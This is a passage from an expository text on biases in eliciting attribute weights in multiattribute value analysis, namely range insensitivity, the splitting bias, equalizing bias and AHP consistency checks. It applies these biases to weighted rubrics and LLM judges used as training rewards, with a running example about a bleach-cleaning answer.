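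Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared direct importance ratings, swing weighting and the trade-off method in two experiments. According to the description in Baron (2000), *Measuring value tradeoffs*, people weighted two features of a job: starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and days of holiday, which ranged from 10 to 20 in one comparison and from 5 to 25 in the other. The wider holiday range should have received about twice as much weight relative to salary. Because the range grew at both ends, doubling is a fair target even for people who value the first few days off more than later ones.

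Doubling the range did not change the importance of holidays in direct ratings. It changed their importance in swing weighting and the trade-off method, but by less than the rule requires. The table gives the index that Monat reports for each method and applies it to the bleach example, assuming that the developer keeps completeness and safety in their old ratio of 3 to 2.

| Method | Range sensitivity index | Resulting weight of accuracy (correct: 0.33) | Response that wins (correct: C) |
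|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance rating | 0.12 | 0.48 | A |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.41 | C, by 0.003 |
| Trade-off method | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.41 to 0.38 | C |

Any index below 0.6 would lead to the wrong choice here, so swing weighting only just gives the right one. Fischer's explanation is that weights respond to ranges when the task makes people compare differences in value across attributes, which a question about importance alone never does.

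The trade-off method's own fault was that it gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. It also states the range of only one attribute, and Baron points out that such questions can produce answers that are very insensitive to that range. Jones-Lee and colleagues found that people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that reduced risk by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. Baron and Greene reduced this insensitivity by specifying neither range and asking people to name two changes, such as an amount of tax and a percentage of parkland, that would matter equally.

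Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's internet experiment found no clear effect of displaying ranges. However, it varied only whether people saw the ranges, not how wide they were, so it could not show whether weights changed enough when the ranges changed.

### Why importance stays put

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people rate importance with a plausible set of options in mind, drawn from general experience, and see no reason to change their ratings when an experimenter adds or removes a few options. Someone who says that price matters most when buying a car is probably thinking of car prices in general. On this account, the ratings are sensible but based on a different range from the one in the formula.

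If so, weights that refer to this intuitive range should describe people's preferences better than weights for ranges chosen by a researcher. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested this and found them no better. Monat objects that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the best and worst levels they had in mind, so the test may have used the wrong ranges.

Monat adds a social explanation. A person who gives safety a low weight because all the options are about equally safe may feel indifferent to safety or fear appearing so. This could affect people who write AI rubrics, since colleagues or the public may read the weights as the company's priorities.

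### When insensitivity is correct

Some of the evidence that critics cite for range insensitivity shows nearly the opposite. Monat counts a 1991 study by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron as evidence of insensitivity, because the range made no difference to attribute weights in five of its six experiments. But Baron reports that participants rated whole options, and that the range did not affect the rate at which they traded one attribute for another. The range rule changes the weights to keep that rate constant, so people who keep it constant without help are doing what the rule requires.

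The main exceptions in that study were attributes such as exam marks, whose meaning depends on their spread. Overall ratings therefore looked like a good way to measure trade-offs for attributes with a clear meaning of their own. Baron later became more pessimistic. Mellers and Cooke had found that the range did affect trade-offs in similar tasks, even for something as concrete as a flat's distance from campus.

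Baron also found that trade-offs depend on the overall size of the numbers. In one experiment, 53 people said how far they would travel to save money on a purchase, or how much more they would pay to travel less. For a CD player, their answers implied that an hour was worth between $16 and $40, depending on the question. For a television that cost three times as much, their answers to the same questions implied between $29 and $76. An hour is worth the same whatever someone is buying, so these people seem to have judged savings as a proportion of the price.

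The evidence from people's choices is also unsettled. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, describe two opposing principles. Under contrast, an attribute that varies widely attracts attention and gets too much weight. Under normalisation, a fixed difference looks small against a wide range, so the attribute gets too little weight. Both have strong experimental support in different settings. Either would make the rate of exchange between attributes change with the range, when it should stay constant.

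### Fixed scales

If people won't adjust their weights when the options change, an analyst can keep the scale fixed instead. Monat calls a scale "local" if it runs from the worst to the best available option, and "global" if it runs between levels that the person regards as terrible and excellent from experience or imagination. In the bleach example, the analyst would still score accuracy from 60% to 100% after the less accurate responses are removed. C then beats A by 0.80 to 0.75 with the original weights. Those weights don't need to change because the remaining responses can differ by at most 0.5 on accuracy, which already reduces its effect on the total score.

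In Monat's example, a buyer chooses among three cars, giving price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On local scales with unadjusted weights, the cheapest car gets 7.0 points out of 10 and the most expensive gets 0.3, although the most expensive is better in every other respect and costs only $200 more. Adjusting the weights with an index of 0.62 still leaves the cheapest car ahead, by 5.07 to 4.94. On a price scale from $20,000 to $12,000, the three prices score between 4.9 and 5.1, and the most expensive car wins.

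In Monat's experiments, participants weighted attributes by importance and used global scales, then repeated the exercise with swing weights and local scales. For cars, all 42 participants got the ranking that Monat considered correct with the first procedure, but six of them reversed the bottom two with the second. Almost a quarter of participants made the corresponding error with televisions. The two procedures did about equally well with electric guitars.

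The standard here is debatable, because the second-best car cost $100 more than the worst for one extra mile per gallon and one more point for style, and somebody could reasonably prefer to save the $100. Still, where the two procedures disagreed about the cars, participants had given a $200 price difference a median weight of 0.33, compared with 0.11 where the procedures agreed. This suggests that many of them were weighting price in general rather than the $200 difference. The results also don't show how the procedures compare in ordinary cases, because Monat designed all three tests around options with nearly equal prices, where unadjusted weights cause the most error.

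Global scales have drawbacks too. Their end points are subjective. In the car experiment, participants put a terrible price anywhere from $22,000 to $60,000, and an excellent one from $10,000 to $22,000. These end points affect the trade-offs as much as the weights do. If our developer took 0% instead of 60% as the worst level of accuracy and kept the weight at 0.5, one more warning would be worth 20 percentage points of accuracy instead of 8. End points also change with experience. Monat describes a colleague whose idea of a terrible petrol price rose from 40 cents a gallon in 1973 to $4. Finally, a straight line is less likely to describe value well over a wide range than over a narrow one.

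The weights are also a difficulty, because Monat's participants were told to consider the four attributes but not told to consider the end points they had just chosen. The procedure works if people have those end points in mind when they rate importance. Monat believes they do, but says this still needs testing. An analyst could avoid the assumption by asking for swing weights between the fixed end points, as some researchers have done. Swing weights refer to whichever scale the analyst uses, local or global, so this would not count the range twice, as Monat worries it would.

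### Reward gain: a similar problem in AI rubrics

An AI judge can give criteria unequal influence even when their weights are equal. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, had a language model decide whether a response met each criterion in a rubric. The score was the logarithm of the probability of answering "yes" minus that of answering "no", so a confident judgment produced a large number. They define a criterion's reward gain as

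Δₖ = (average score when a response meets criterion k) − (average score when it doesn't)

A criterion with weight wₖ then affects the expected reward in proportion to wₖ × Δₖ. For Mistral-7B, a small model that served as one of the judges, the gain averaged 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Suppose a bleach rubric has three criteria with equal weights. The gain is 20 for "tells the user to open a window", 8 for "suits a painted wall" and 6 for "explains the steps clearly". A response that meets only the first criterion typically earns 20 points, while one that meets only the other two earns 14. The first response ranks higher because the judge was surer about the first criterion, although nobody decided that opening a window was worth more than the other two criteria combined.

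Fan and colleagues measured how often the rewards put a whole group of responses in the correct order. When each criterion counted equally, the correct order depended on how many criteria a response met. They used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had a gain of 1. With Mistral-7B, this lowered the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.30% to 70.26%. In the worst case, with a larger judge and a different dataset, the share fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

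The remedy fails because it also rescales the noise. If each score in the example fluctuates by about 4 points, dividing by the gain leaves a fluctuation of 4/20 = 0.2 for the window criterion and 4/6 = 0.67 for clarity. Clarity, which the judge can barely assess, now contributes the most random error. The researchers also estimated each gain from a single group of responses, and a group in the second dataset had only six responses, so some estimates were probably poor.

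The imbalance can help. Mistral-7B's scores put a pair of responses in the right order 99.00% of the time when the better response met the criteria with larger gains, and 86.44% of the time when the worse one did. Fan and colleagues therefore limit the imbalance without removing it. They find a typical low score and a typical high score in each group of responses, and move any score outside this range to the nearer of the two. This raised the two shares from 75.30% to 77.22% and from 36.99% to 42.12%.

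They also tested weights, using two judges and five ways of turning scores into a reward. The benchmark gave "hard" criteria a weight of 3 and "soft" ones a weight of 1. Compared with equal weights, these official weights lowered the share of groups in the correct order in four of the ten settings, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. The falls were all smaller than one percentage point, so the weights did little harm. It is more striking that applying them to the judge's scores often failed to improve the ranking, because the same weights defined the correct order in this test.

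Weights that a small neural network learned from labelled examples did better, raising the share in nine of the ten settings and lowering it by 0.19 points in the tenth. These weights probably compensated for some of the differences in gain and noise between criteria. If so, they reflect both the judge's behaviour and people's values, and a developer could not read them as trade-off weights.

### Where the analogy holds

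Reward gain and attribute range create the same arithmetical problem, because a weight can't be interpreted without knowing the spread of the scores it multiplies. Adding raw judge scores is like adding percentage points of accuracy to numbers of warnings without first putting both on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, a wider attribute range means that more is at stake. If the responses differ by 40 points of accuracy instead of 20, choosing well on accuracy is worth twice as much, so its weight should rise. A larger reward gain means only that the judge separates "met" from "not met" more sharply. That may be a reason for the developer to rely on the verdict more, but it is no reason to value the criterion more.

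Rescaling weights to a new attribute range is exact if the value functions are right, but rescaling scores to equal gains magnifies errors. An attribute range also measures how much the responses differ, which reward gain does not.

### When training changes the responses

Developers usually set weights before training, and training then changes the responses. None of these studies collected weights beforehand and checked them against the later responses, so the following is inference.

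Suppose training improves the model until every answer to the bleach question is between 90% and 100% accurate. If the reward still measures accuracy on the scale from 60% to 100%, the old weights remain correct. Accuracy will account for less of the difference between responses, as it should. But if the developer's software rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1 within every batch, the accuracy weight of 0.5 applies to a range of only 10 points. One more warning is then worth 2 points of accuracy instead of 8, so training favors small gains in accuracy at the expense of safety. With this rescaling, the correct weights would be 0.20 for accuracy, 0.48 for completeness and 0.32 for safety.

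Rescaling the total reward does not cause this problem, because it scales every criterion by the same factor and leaves the rates of exchange between them unchanged. Fan and colleagues' training procedure does this when it divides differences in total reward by their spread within each group of responses.

Ratings on a fixed scale, like the 0-to-4 ratings in HelpSteer2, offer some protection against changes in the range of options if a 3 keeps its meaning. When Monat asked 42 people to rate two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88% said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew. Labellers, too, probably don't rate responses only against the others in the batch. But the responses they remember will improve as models do. If an answer that once earned a 3 for correctness now earns a 2, weights chosen for the old ratings no longer express the same trade-offs.

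A fixed scale also fails when training widens the range. If the model starts to recommend adding ammonia to the bleach, a safety scale that runs from three warnings to five has no level for that response. Counting it as one or two missing warnings would let a few extra steps offset advice that produces poisonous gas. The developer would need to set a new worst level for safety and a new weight.

Judge scores may also shift during training. Fan and colleagues recalculate their limits for every new group of responses. A model trained this way scored 52.24 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.83 for one trained on the raw scores and 43.32 before training. They did not test limits fixed at the start of training, so it is unclear how much the recalculation contributed. The recalculation also changes only the scores, not the weights.

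A reward model trained on choices learns the rates at which labellers traded one quality for another among the early responses, even though it has no explicit scale to adjust. Those rates remain valid only if labellers would trade accuracy for safety at the same rate among later, more similar responses. The results on choice conflict, so it is uncertain whether they would. A developer could test this by having labellers compare the same pairs of responses twice, once among responses that vary widely in accuracy and once among responses that hardly vary in it.

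## What happens to weights when attributes are split or grouped?

A list of attributes can include the same concern once or split it into several entries. In the bleach example, suppose the responses differ in safety only in whether they tell the user to wear gloves and to open a window. The developer could list safety as one attribute with a weight of 0.2, or list the two warnings separately and, if they are equally valuable, give each a weight of 0.1. The total should be 0.2 either way, because the responses and the developer's values are the same.

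### The splitting bias

In practice, when an attribute is split into parts, the total weight people give it usually rises. Decision analysts call this the splitting bias. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight attributes in value trees, diagrams that divide general objectives into specific attributes. The trees had three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. Participants gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree described in more detail.

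This happened with several weighting techniques, but somewhat less when the researchers derived the weights from holistic judgments than when they asked for each weight separately. That is evidence against asking for weights separately. Doing so requires a list of attributes, and whoever writes the list unintentionally influences the answers.

Holistic judgments reduced the bias but did not remove it. Weber and colleagues attribute the bias to salience, meaning that people think more readily of attributes that are spelled out. Labellers who compare two AI responses don't weight a list of attributes, but they have usually read guidelines. Guidelines with three paragraphs on tone and one on accuracy could plausibly lead them to give tone too much weight, though this experiment did not test that.

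Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) point out in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* that range insensitivity is another explanation. When an analyst splits an attribute, less is at stake in each part, so each part should get less weight than the whole did. Our developer's importance ratings of 10, 6 and 4 gave accuracy a weight of 0.5. If the developer now rates each half of accuracy at 10, because each sounds as important as accuracy itself, the two halves have a total weight of 20/30, or 0.67.

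Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments on splitting, all of which reported different weights for split and unsplit attributes. One was Borcherding and von Winterfeldt's *The effect of varying value trees on multiattribute evaluations* (1988), in which different people saw different value trees. It also found that an objective got more weight when it appeared higher in the tree.

Most of this evidence comes from students with nothing at stake. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, and tested whether instruction and training could prevent the bias. Most of the students avoided it, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight of a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it. The students' success may not mean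 much, since Marttunen and colleagues report that some treated the task as a calculation exercise in minimising the bias.

### A pull towards equal weights

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain such effects by anchoring. They suppose that people begin by giving equal weight to all the attributes in a group, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too early. The idea can be illustrated with a simple formula:

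stated weight = (1 − a) × true weight + a × (1/n)

Here n is the number of attributes that the person weights together, and a is the strength of the bias towards equal weights. If a is 0, there is no bias, and if a is 1, the person gives every attribute the same weight regardless of preference.

Suppose two attributes have true weights of 0.5 each. The pull has no effect, because the weights are already equal. The analyst then splits the first attribute into two parts with true weights of 0.25 each. With a pull of 0.4, each part gets 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.283. Together they get 0.57, and the unsplit attribute falls to 0.43. Splitting the first attribute into four equal parts would raise its total to 0.62.

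A pull of 0.4 is plausible, since the errors in the two ski experiments correspond to pulls of about 0.3 and 0.4 in this formula. These errors came from choices and ratings of whole trips, so holistic judgments can have the same fault.

Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model with employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the electricity system. Each employee weighted the attributes both in a single list and group by group. The model's estimates supported the hypothesis that people start from equal weights and adjust too little.

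### Averages and individuals

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights. If one developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and tone 0.2, and another does the reverse, both attributes average 0.5, so the group seems to weight them equally although neither developer does.

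The objection is narrower for splitting. If the same people weight both versions of a list, a change in the average total shows that some people's totals changed. It doesn't show how many people's did, or whether others changed in the opposite direction.

Pöyhönen gives an example with two objectives, one divided into two attributes and the other into four. On average, participants gave the second objective about half of the weight when it was undivided, but gave its four attributes a total of 0.64. One of them gave it 0.77 and 0.79 in the two cases, which is almost perfectly consistent.

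In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen examined individual answers and found that splitting an attribute could lower its total weight as well as raise it, and could change the order of the attributes. A constant bias towards equal weights cannot explain the decreases, because under such a bias splitting an attribute would always raise its total weight.

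They trace these changes to people's habit of using numbers as ranks and to the requirement that weights sum to 1. Suppose our developer splits accuracy into two parts with true weights of 0.26 and 0.24. Completeness, at 0.3, now ranks first, followed by the two parts of accuracy and then safety. The table shows what happens if the developer uses SMARTER, or moves in steps of ten points in the other two methods.

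| Method | Numbers before the split | Weight of accuracy before | Numbers after the split | Total weight of accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMARTER | Ranks only | 0.61 | Ranks only | 0.42 |
| SMART | 30, 20, 10 | 0.50 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.50 |
| Swing weighting | 100, 90, 80 | 0.37 | 100, 90, 80, 70 | 0.50 |

The same split lowers the weight of accuracy, leaves it unchanged or raises it, depending on the method. With SMARTER, the shift occurs without any mistake by the developer, because formulas based on ranks can produce it even when the person is entirely consistent, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen show.

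### One list or several groups

In flat weighting, a person weights all the attributes in one list. In hierarchical weighting, they weight the attributes within each group and the groups against each other, and the analyst multiplies each attribute's weight within its group by the group's weight. The developer could put accuracy and completeness in a group called "usefulness" and give that group a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2. If accuracy gets 0.625 of the weight within the group, its final weight is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, as before.

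Hierarchical and nonhierarchical weighting should give the same weights, but hierarchical weights are usually more spread out. Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987), in *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, had 37 people without special expertise use both procedures to compare nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. The hierarchical procedure produced higher ratios between weights. One likely reason is that ratios multiply, so someone who says 3 to 1 for the groups and 3 to 1 within a group has produced a ratio of 9 to 1, which they might never have stated directly.

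A wider spread of weights isn't necessarily more accurate. Participants who preferred different energy options gave much the same weights, and the resulting model generally failed to match the overall judgments of those who favoured nuclear power. Stillwell and colleagues suspect that people gave socially desirable weights or ignored the attribute ranges, problems that grouping the attributes doesn't solve.

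Grouping also creates a bias. If people are drawn towards equal weights for the groups, attributes in small groups tend to get more weight because they share their group's weight with fewer others. The table applies this pull, at a strength of 0.4, to the developer's true weights.

| What the developer weights | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
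| True weights, no pull | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Three attributes in one list | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.705 |
| One list, with safety split into two warnings | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Usefulness against safety, then accuracy against completeness | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Splitting safety and grouping the other two attributes have almost the same effect, and both change which response wins.

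Marttunen and colleagues call the effect of uneven groups the asymmetry bias, and looked for it in 61 published environmental and energy decisions. Nearly all of these cases used hierarchical weighting. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights from trees with uneven branches, the attributes in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly equal total weights despite their different sizes.

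In 20 sets, the attribute with the highest weight was not in the branch with the highest weight. In 17 of these, it was in the smallest branch.

The asymmetry bias would produce this pattern, but it could also arise without any bias. Cost alone may really matter as much as five environmental attributes together, and the importance of a tree's branch need not be proportional to the number of attributes in it. Since nobody knew the participants' true weights, we can't tell from these cases how much of the pattern was error.

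### Are people's weights too similar?

Equalizing bias is the tendency to give attributes weights that are too similar. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision‐making*, compared five methods using 146 university students choosing a form of public transport. AHP and the best-worst method showed less of the bias than SMART, swing weighting and point allocation. Hierarchical weighting reduced it in all five methods, though by different amounts.

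Weights that are equalized less are not necessarily more accurate, so tests against known weights are more informative. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which the actual weights were known. Both SMART and swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones.

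Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of a tendency to equalize weights in real decisions. They examined 96 sets of weights, each covering two to four main objectives. The highest weight averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15, and the lowest was more than 80% of the highest in only 5% of the sets. Even when the main objectives were economic, social and environmental, which many people might feel obliged to treat equally, the weights were close to equal in only 5 of 55 sets.

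These results show that people with a real interest in a decision seldom give equal weights, but not that their weights differ enough. With three objectives and a pull of 0.4 toward equal weights, true weights of 0.49 and 0.03 would produce stated weights of 0.43 and 0.15. The person would appear to discriminate well between objectives while giving the least important one five times its true weight.

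### Duplicate criteria in rubrics

These experiments all concern people, but a weighted rubric can have the same problem through arithmetic alone. Suppose a rubric for the bleach question gives equal weight to accuracy, friendliness, politeness and reassurance (a pull of 1 in the formula above). A pleasant but inaccurate response scores 3 out of 4, and an accurate but brusque one scores 1 out of 4. Tone counts three times as much as accuracy, though the developer may never have decided that it should.

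Unequal weights don't necessarily help. With the points from *Rubrics as Rewards*, three Important criteria for tone outweigh one Essential criterion for accuracy by 2.1 to 1.0, and even four Optional ones do. Deriving the weights from pairwise comparisons doesn't remove the problem either if the three tone criteria enter the comparisons separately.

Overlap between criteria makes the problem worse. Suppose three criteria, friendly, polite and reassuring, each vary equally. If friendly responses are nearly always polite and reassuring, the three scores rise and fall together, and their total varies about three times as much as a single score. If the criteria were independent, the total would vary only √3, or about 1.7, times as much, because a response would often meet some and fail others.

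When a language model writes a new rubric for each prompt, the number of criteria on each subject may vary. One prompt might get a single criterion about tone and the next might get four. The model would then be trained on different trade-offs between tone and accuracy from one prompt to the next, for reasons unrelated to the prompts.

A rubric with many minor criteria could also let a response make up for a serious error by getting trivial things right. In the environmental cases with more than 20 attributes, over two-thirds of the attributes had weights of 0.05 or less. In three cases with 17 to 27 attributes, the five to eight least important ones together had as much weight as the most important one. Marttunen and colleagues suggest looking for ways to simplify any list of more than 15 attributes.

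### Merging, grouping and testing

The simplest remedy for duplicate criteria, such as "friendly", "reassuring" and "polite", is to merge them into one, such as "the tone suits a worried user". A developer can look for candidates by checking which criteria responses tend to meet or fail together, but criteria that go together aren't always duplicates. Accuracy and completeness may go together, for example, yet each has value without the other. The developer should also ask whether a response that is already friendly and reassuring becomes noticeably better by being polite. If it doesn't, scoring the criteria separately counts the same benefit more than once.

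Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, advise against describing some objectives in great detail and others in little detail. One suggestion is to ask people with different concerns to contribute attributes, since environmentalists will add detail about the environment and engineers about cost and performance. For a rubric, this would mean consulting people who know about household chemicals as well as people who know about writing style.

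If the separate criteria are useful for scoring, the developer can keep them and weight the top level first. Accuracy might get 0.8 and tone 0.2, with the 0.2 then split among the three tone criteria. If a fourth is added, the split changes but tone's total weight stays at 0.2. Some analysts also hide the lower level until people have weighted the main objectives, so that people don't give an objective extra weight because it has a long list of criteria under it.

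People can't judge how much an improvement in "tone" is worth without knowing what it includes, so Marttunen and colleagues prefer starting at the bottom of the tree. For a rubric, a reasonable compromise is to describe the whole range at the top level, from a response that fails every tone criterion to one that meets them all. The developer can then guard against the asymmetry bias by comparing single criteria from different groups. For example, if tone has only one criterion and accuracy has eight, the developer can ask whether the tone criterion is really worth more than any of the accuracy criteria.

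Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also recommend ranking attributes before weighting them, and judging ratios instead of dividing up points. Another of their remedies is to choose the ends of the attribute ranges so that the correct weights are similar. In the bleach example, a range of 16 percentage points of accuracy is worth as much as the two warnings, so a developer could ask about that range and the equalizing bias would distort the answers little. The developer would still have to rescale the answers to the ranges in the actual data, and would need a rough idea of the weights beforehand to choose suitable ranges.

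A developer who isn't sure whether raters have a splitting bias can test for it on part of the sample. A random half of these raters weight accuracy and tone, and the other half weight accuracy, friendliness, politeness and reassurance. Suppose tone gets an average weight of 0.32 in the first group, and its three parts get an average total of 0.42 in the second. Splitting tone raises its equal share in the formula from 1/2 to 3/4, so the difference of 0.10 is a quarter of the pull, which is therefore 0.4. Removing the pull from the first group's answer gives an estimated true weight for tone of (0.32 − 0.4 × 0.5)/0.6 = 0.20.

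If raters' weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, this needs about 36 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. The correction is also only as good as the formula. Increases for some raters could cancel out decreases for others. Asking some raters to weight both versions, far enough apart in time that they don't repeat their first answers, would show whether this was happening.

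The same test would work for a language model that assigns weights to criteria, as GPT-4o does in *Focal Reward*. A developer could give the model the same questions with split and merged versions of a rubric, then compare the total weight it gives each subject. Experiments on people are a reason to run this test, but the developer can't predict the result from them.

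## What do consistency checks catch, and what do they miss?

Nobody can look up a person's true trade-off weights, but an analyst can ask questions whose answers should agree and check whether they do. This can involve adding redundant questions, reversing the order of the options, using a second weighting method, or repeating the questions days later. These checks detect different errors, and a person can pass all of them and still give the wrong weights.

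### What each check can detect

In the trade-off method, two answers are enough to weight three attributes, and the resulting weights always fit those two answers. The analyst therefore can't detect a mistake without asking a third question. The developer in the bleach example was indifferent at 84% and 76% accuracy, which made completeness worth 0.6 times as much as accuracy, and safety 0.4 times as much. If those weights are right, the developer should judge a response with about seven useful steps and three warnings to be as good as one with two steps and five warnings. If the developer says five steps instead of seven, at least one of the three answers is wrong, though the analyst can't tell which.

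Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend redundant questions for every weighting method. In SMART and swing weighting, the only redundancy is the initial ranking, which can reveal that two weights are in reversed order but not that the ratio between them is wrong.

Showing a pair of responses again with the sides swapped tests whether position affects choices. A labeller who picks the left-hand response both times has chosen by position. Showing every pair twice doubles the work. It takes less work to assign the sides at random and count how often the left-hand response wins. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, people chose the left-hand response in 51% of comparisons, excluding ties.

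*LLMAdBench* shows no sign that some people favoured the left-hand option while others favoured the right, a pattern that an average near 50% could hide. The share of left-hand choices varied between people with a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 7 points if each person made about 49 comparisons without any position bias.

A second method can reveal distortions specific to one response format, such as the high ratios that AHP's verbal scale produces, but not distortions that both methods share. If direct rating and swing weighting both pulled weights 40% of the way towards equality, each would give accuracy a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.50, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

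Asking the same questions again after a delay measures how much a person's answers fluctuate. It misses errors that the person makes every time, and it can't distinguish carelessness from a change of mind.

### AHP's consistency ratio

AHP includes redundant questions by design, because people compare every pair of attributes. Its consistency index (CI) and consistency ratio (CR) measure how far the answers conflict:

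CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

CR = CI/RI

Here n is the number of attributes and λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of answers, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. RI, the random index, is the average CI of matrices filled with random ratios. Its usual value for three attributes is 0.58. A CR of 0 means perfect consistency, and a CR of 1 means the answers conflict as much as random ones do on average. Analysts usually ask people to reconsider their answers if CR exceeds 0.10.

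λmax is easy to calculate for three attributes. The ratio of accuracy to safety should equal the ratio of accuracy to completeness times the ratio of completeness to safety. Dividing this product by the accuracy-to-safety ratio that the person actually gave, then taking the cube root, gives q, and λmax = 1 + q + 1/q. The table applies this formula to two sets of answers that use only the label "moderately more important", which stands for 3.

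| | Answers in a consistent order | Answers in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with completeness | 3 | 3 |
| Completeness compared with safety | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy compared with safety | 3 | 1/3 |
| q | 1.442 | 3 |
| λmax | 3.136 | 4.333 |
| CI | 0.068 | 0.667 |
| CR | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| Weights for accuracy, completeness and safety | 0.58, 0.28, 0.14 | 0.33 each |

Both sets exceed the limit of 0.10, but only the cycle contains a contradiction. Someone who ranks accuracy above completeness, completeness above safety and safety above accuracy has no overall ranking, so AHP makes the weights equal. The ordered answers give a clear ranking, which the weights preserve. These answers fail the check because the first two imply a value of 9 (3 × 3) for the last, and the person said 3. That person may have used "moderately" for every noticeable difference, and changing the last answer from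 3 to 5 would lower CR to 0.03.

The scale's upper limit can cause the same problem. Suppose accuracy is 5 times as important as completeness, and completeness 5 times as important as safety. Accuracy is then 25 times as important as safety, but the scale stops at 9. The closest answers the scale allows have a CR of 0.101, so they narrowly fail the consistency check.

The limit can also miss real contradictions. If the analyst accepts ratios between whole numbers, a cycle of three ratios of 1.3 gives a CR of only 0.06. With many attributes, even a larger contradiction can pass, because the compatible answers dilute it. If a person says that ten attributes are all equally important, except for three that form the cycle in the table, CR is 0.03 (RI is 1.49 for ten attributes). An analyst looking for contradictory rankings should check for cycles directly and not rely on CR.

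### Consistent answers can be wrong

The easiest way to be consistent is to say that everything is equally important. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, all the participants with perfectly consistent trade-off answers did this. Such a person would get a CR of 0 in AHP.

Exaggerated answers can also be perfectly consistent. If our developer overstated the true ratios of 1.67, 1.5 and 2.5 by squaring them, the answers would be 2.78, 2.25 and 6.25. CR would be 0 because 2.78 × 2.25 is 6.25, but the weight of accuracy would rise from 0.50 to 0.66.

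AI judges, too, can be consistent but wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two language models score 300 answers three times each, using the same rubric. One model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average ratings of nine people. The people agreed closely with each other, so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlations. The more consistent model also scored answers an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Both judges were old, small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge may well agree better with people, but its developer would have to compare its scores with people's ratings to find out.

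A judge may give stable scores partly because it fails to detect changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven AI judges with two kinds of small edits, those that should alter the verdict and those that changed only the style. Judges that scored high for stability under style edits (0.945) scored only 0.319 for responding to edits that mattered. They largely missed edits that made a claim more definite. In the bleach example, such a judge might give the same score to "this usually removes the mould" and "this always removes the mould".

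Agreement between AI judges doesn't prove that they are accurate either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were. Their agreement with each other was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33.

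The study concludes that the judges share a pattern that differs from human judgment. That is plausible, but the human average was a poor benchmark. If agreement among three raters is 0.09, the reliability of their average is only about 0.23, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at about √0.23, or 0.48. The judges fell short of that, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

### Asking people again after a delay

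Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In every session, the same six pairs of patients appeared twice among many other pairs. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

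Three of the pairs had an obvious answer, and people gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. Participants disagreed with one another on the other three pairs, and gave their own usual answer 86% to 88% of the time on average. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

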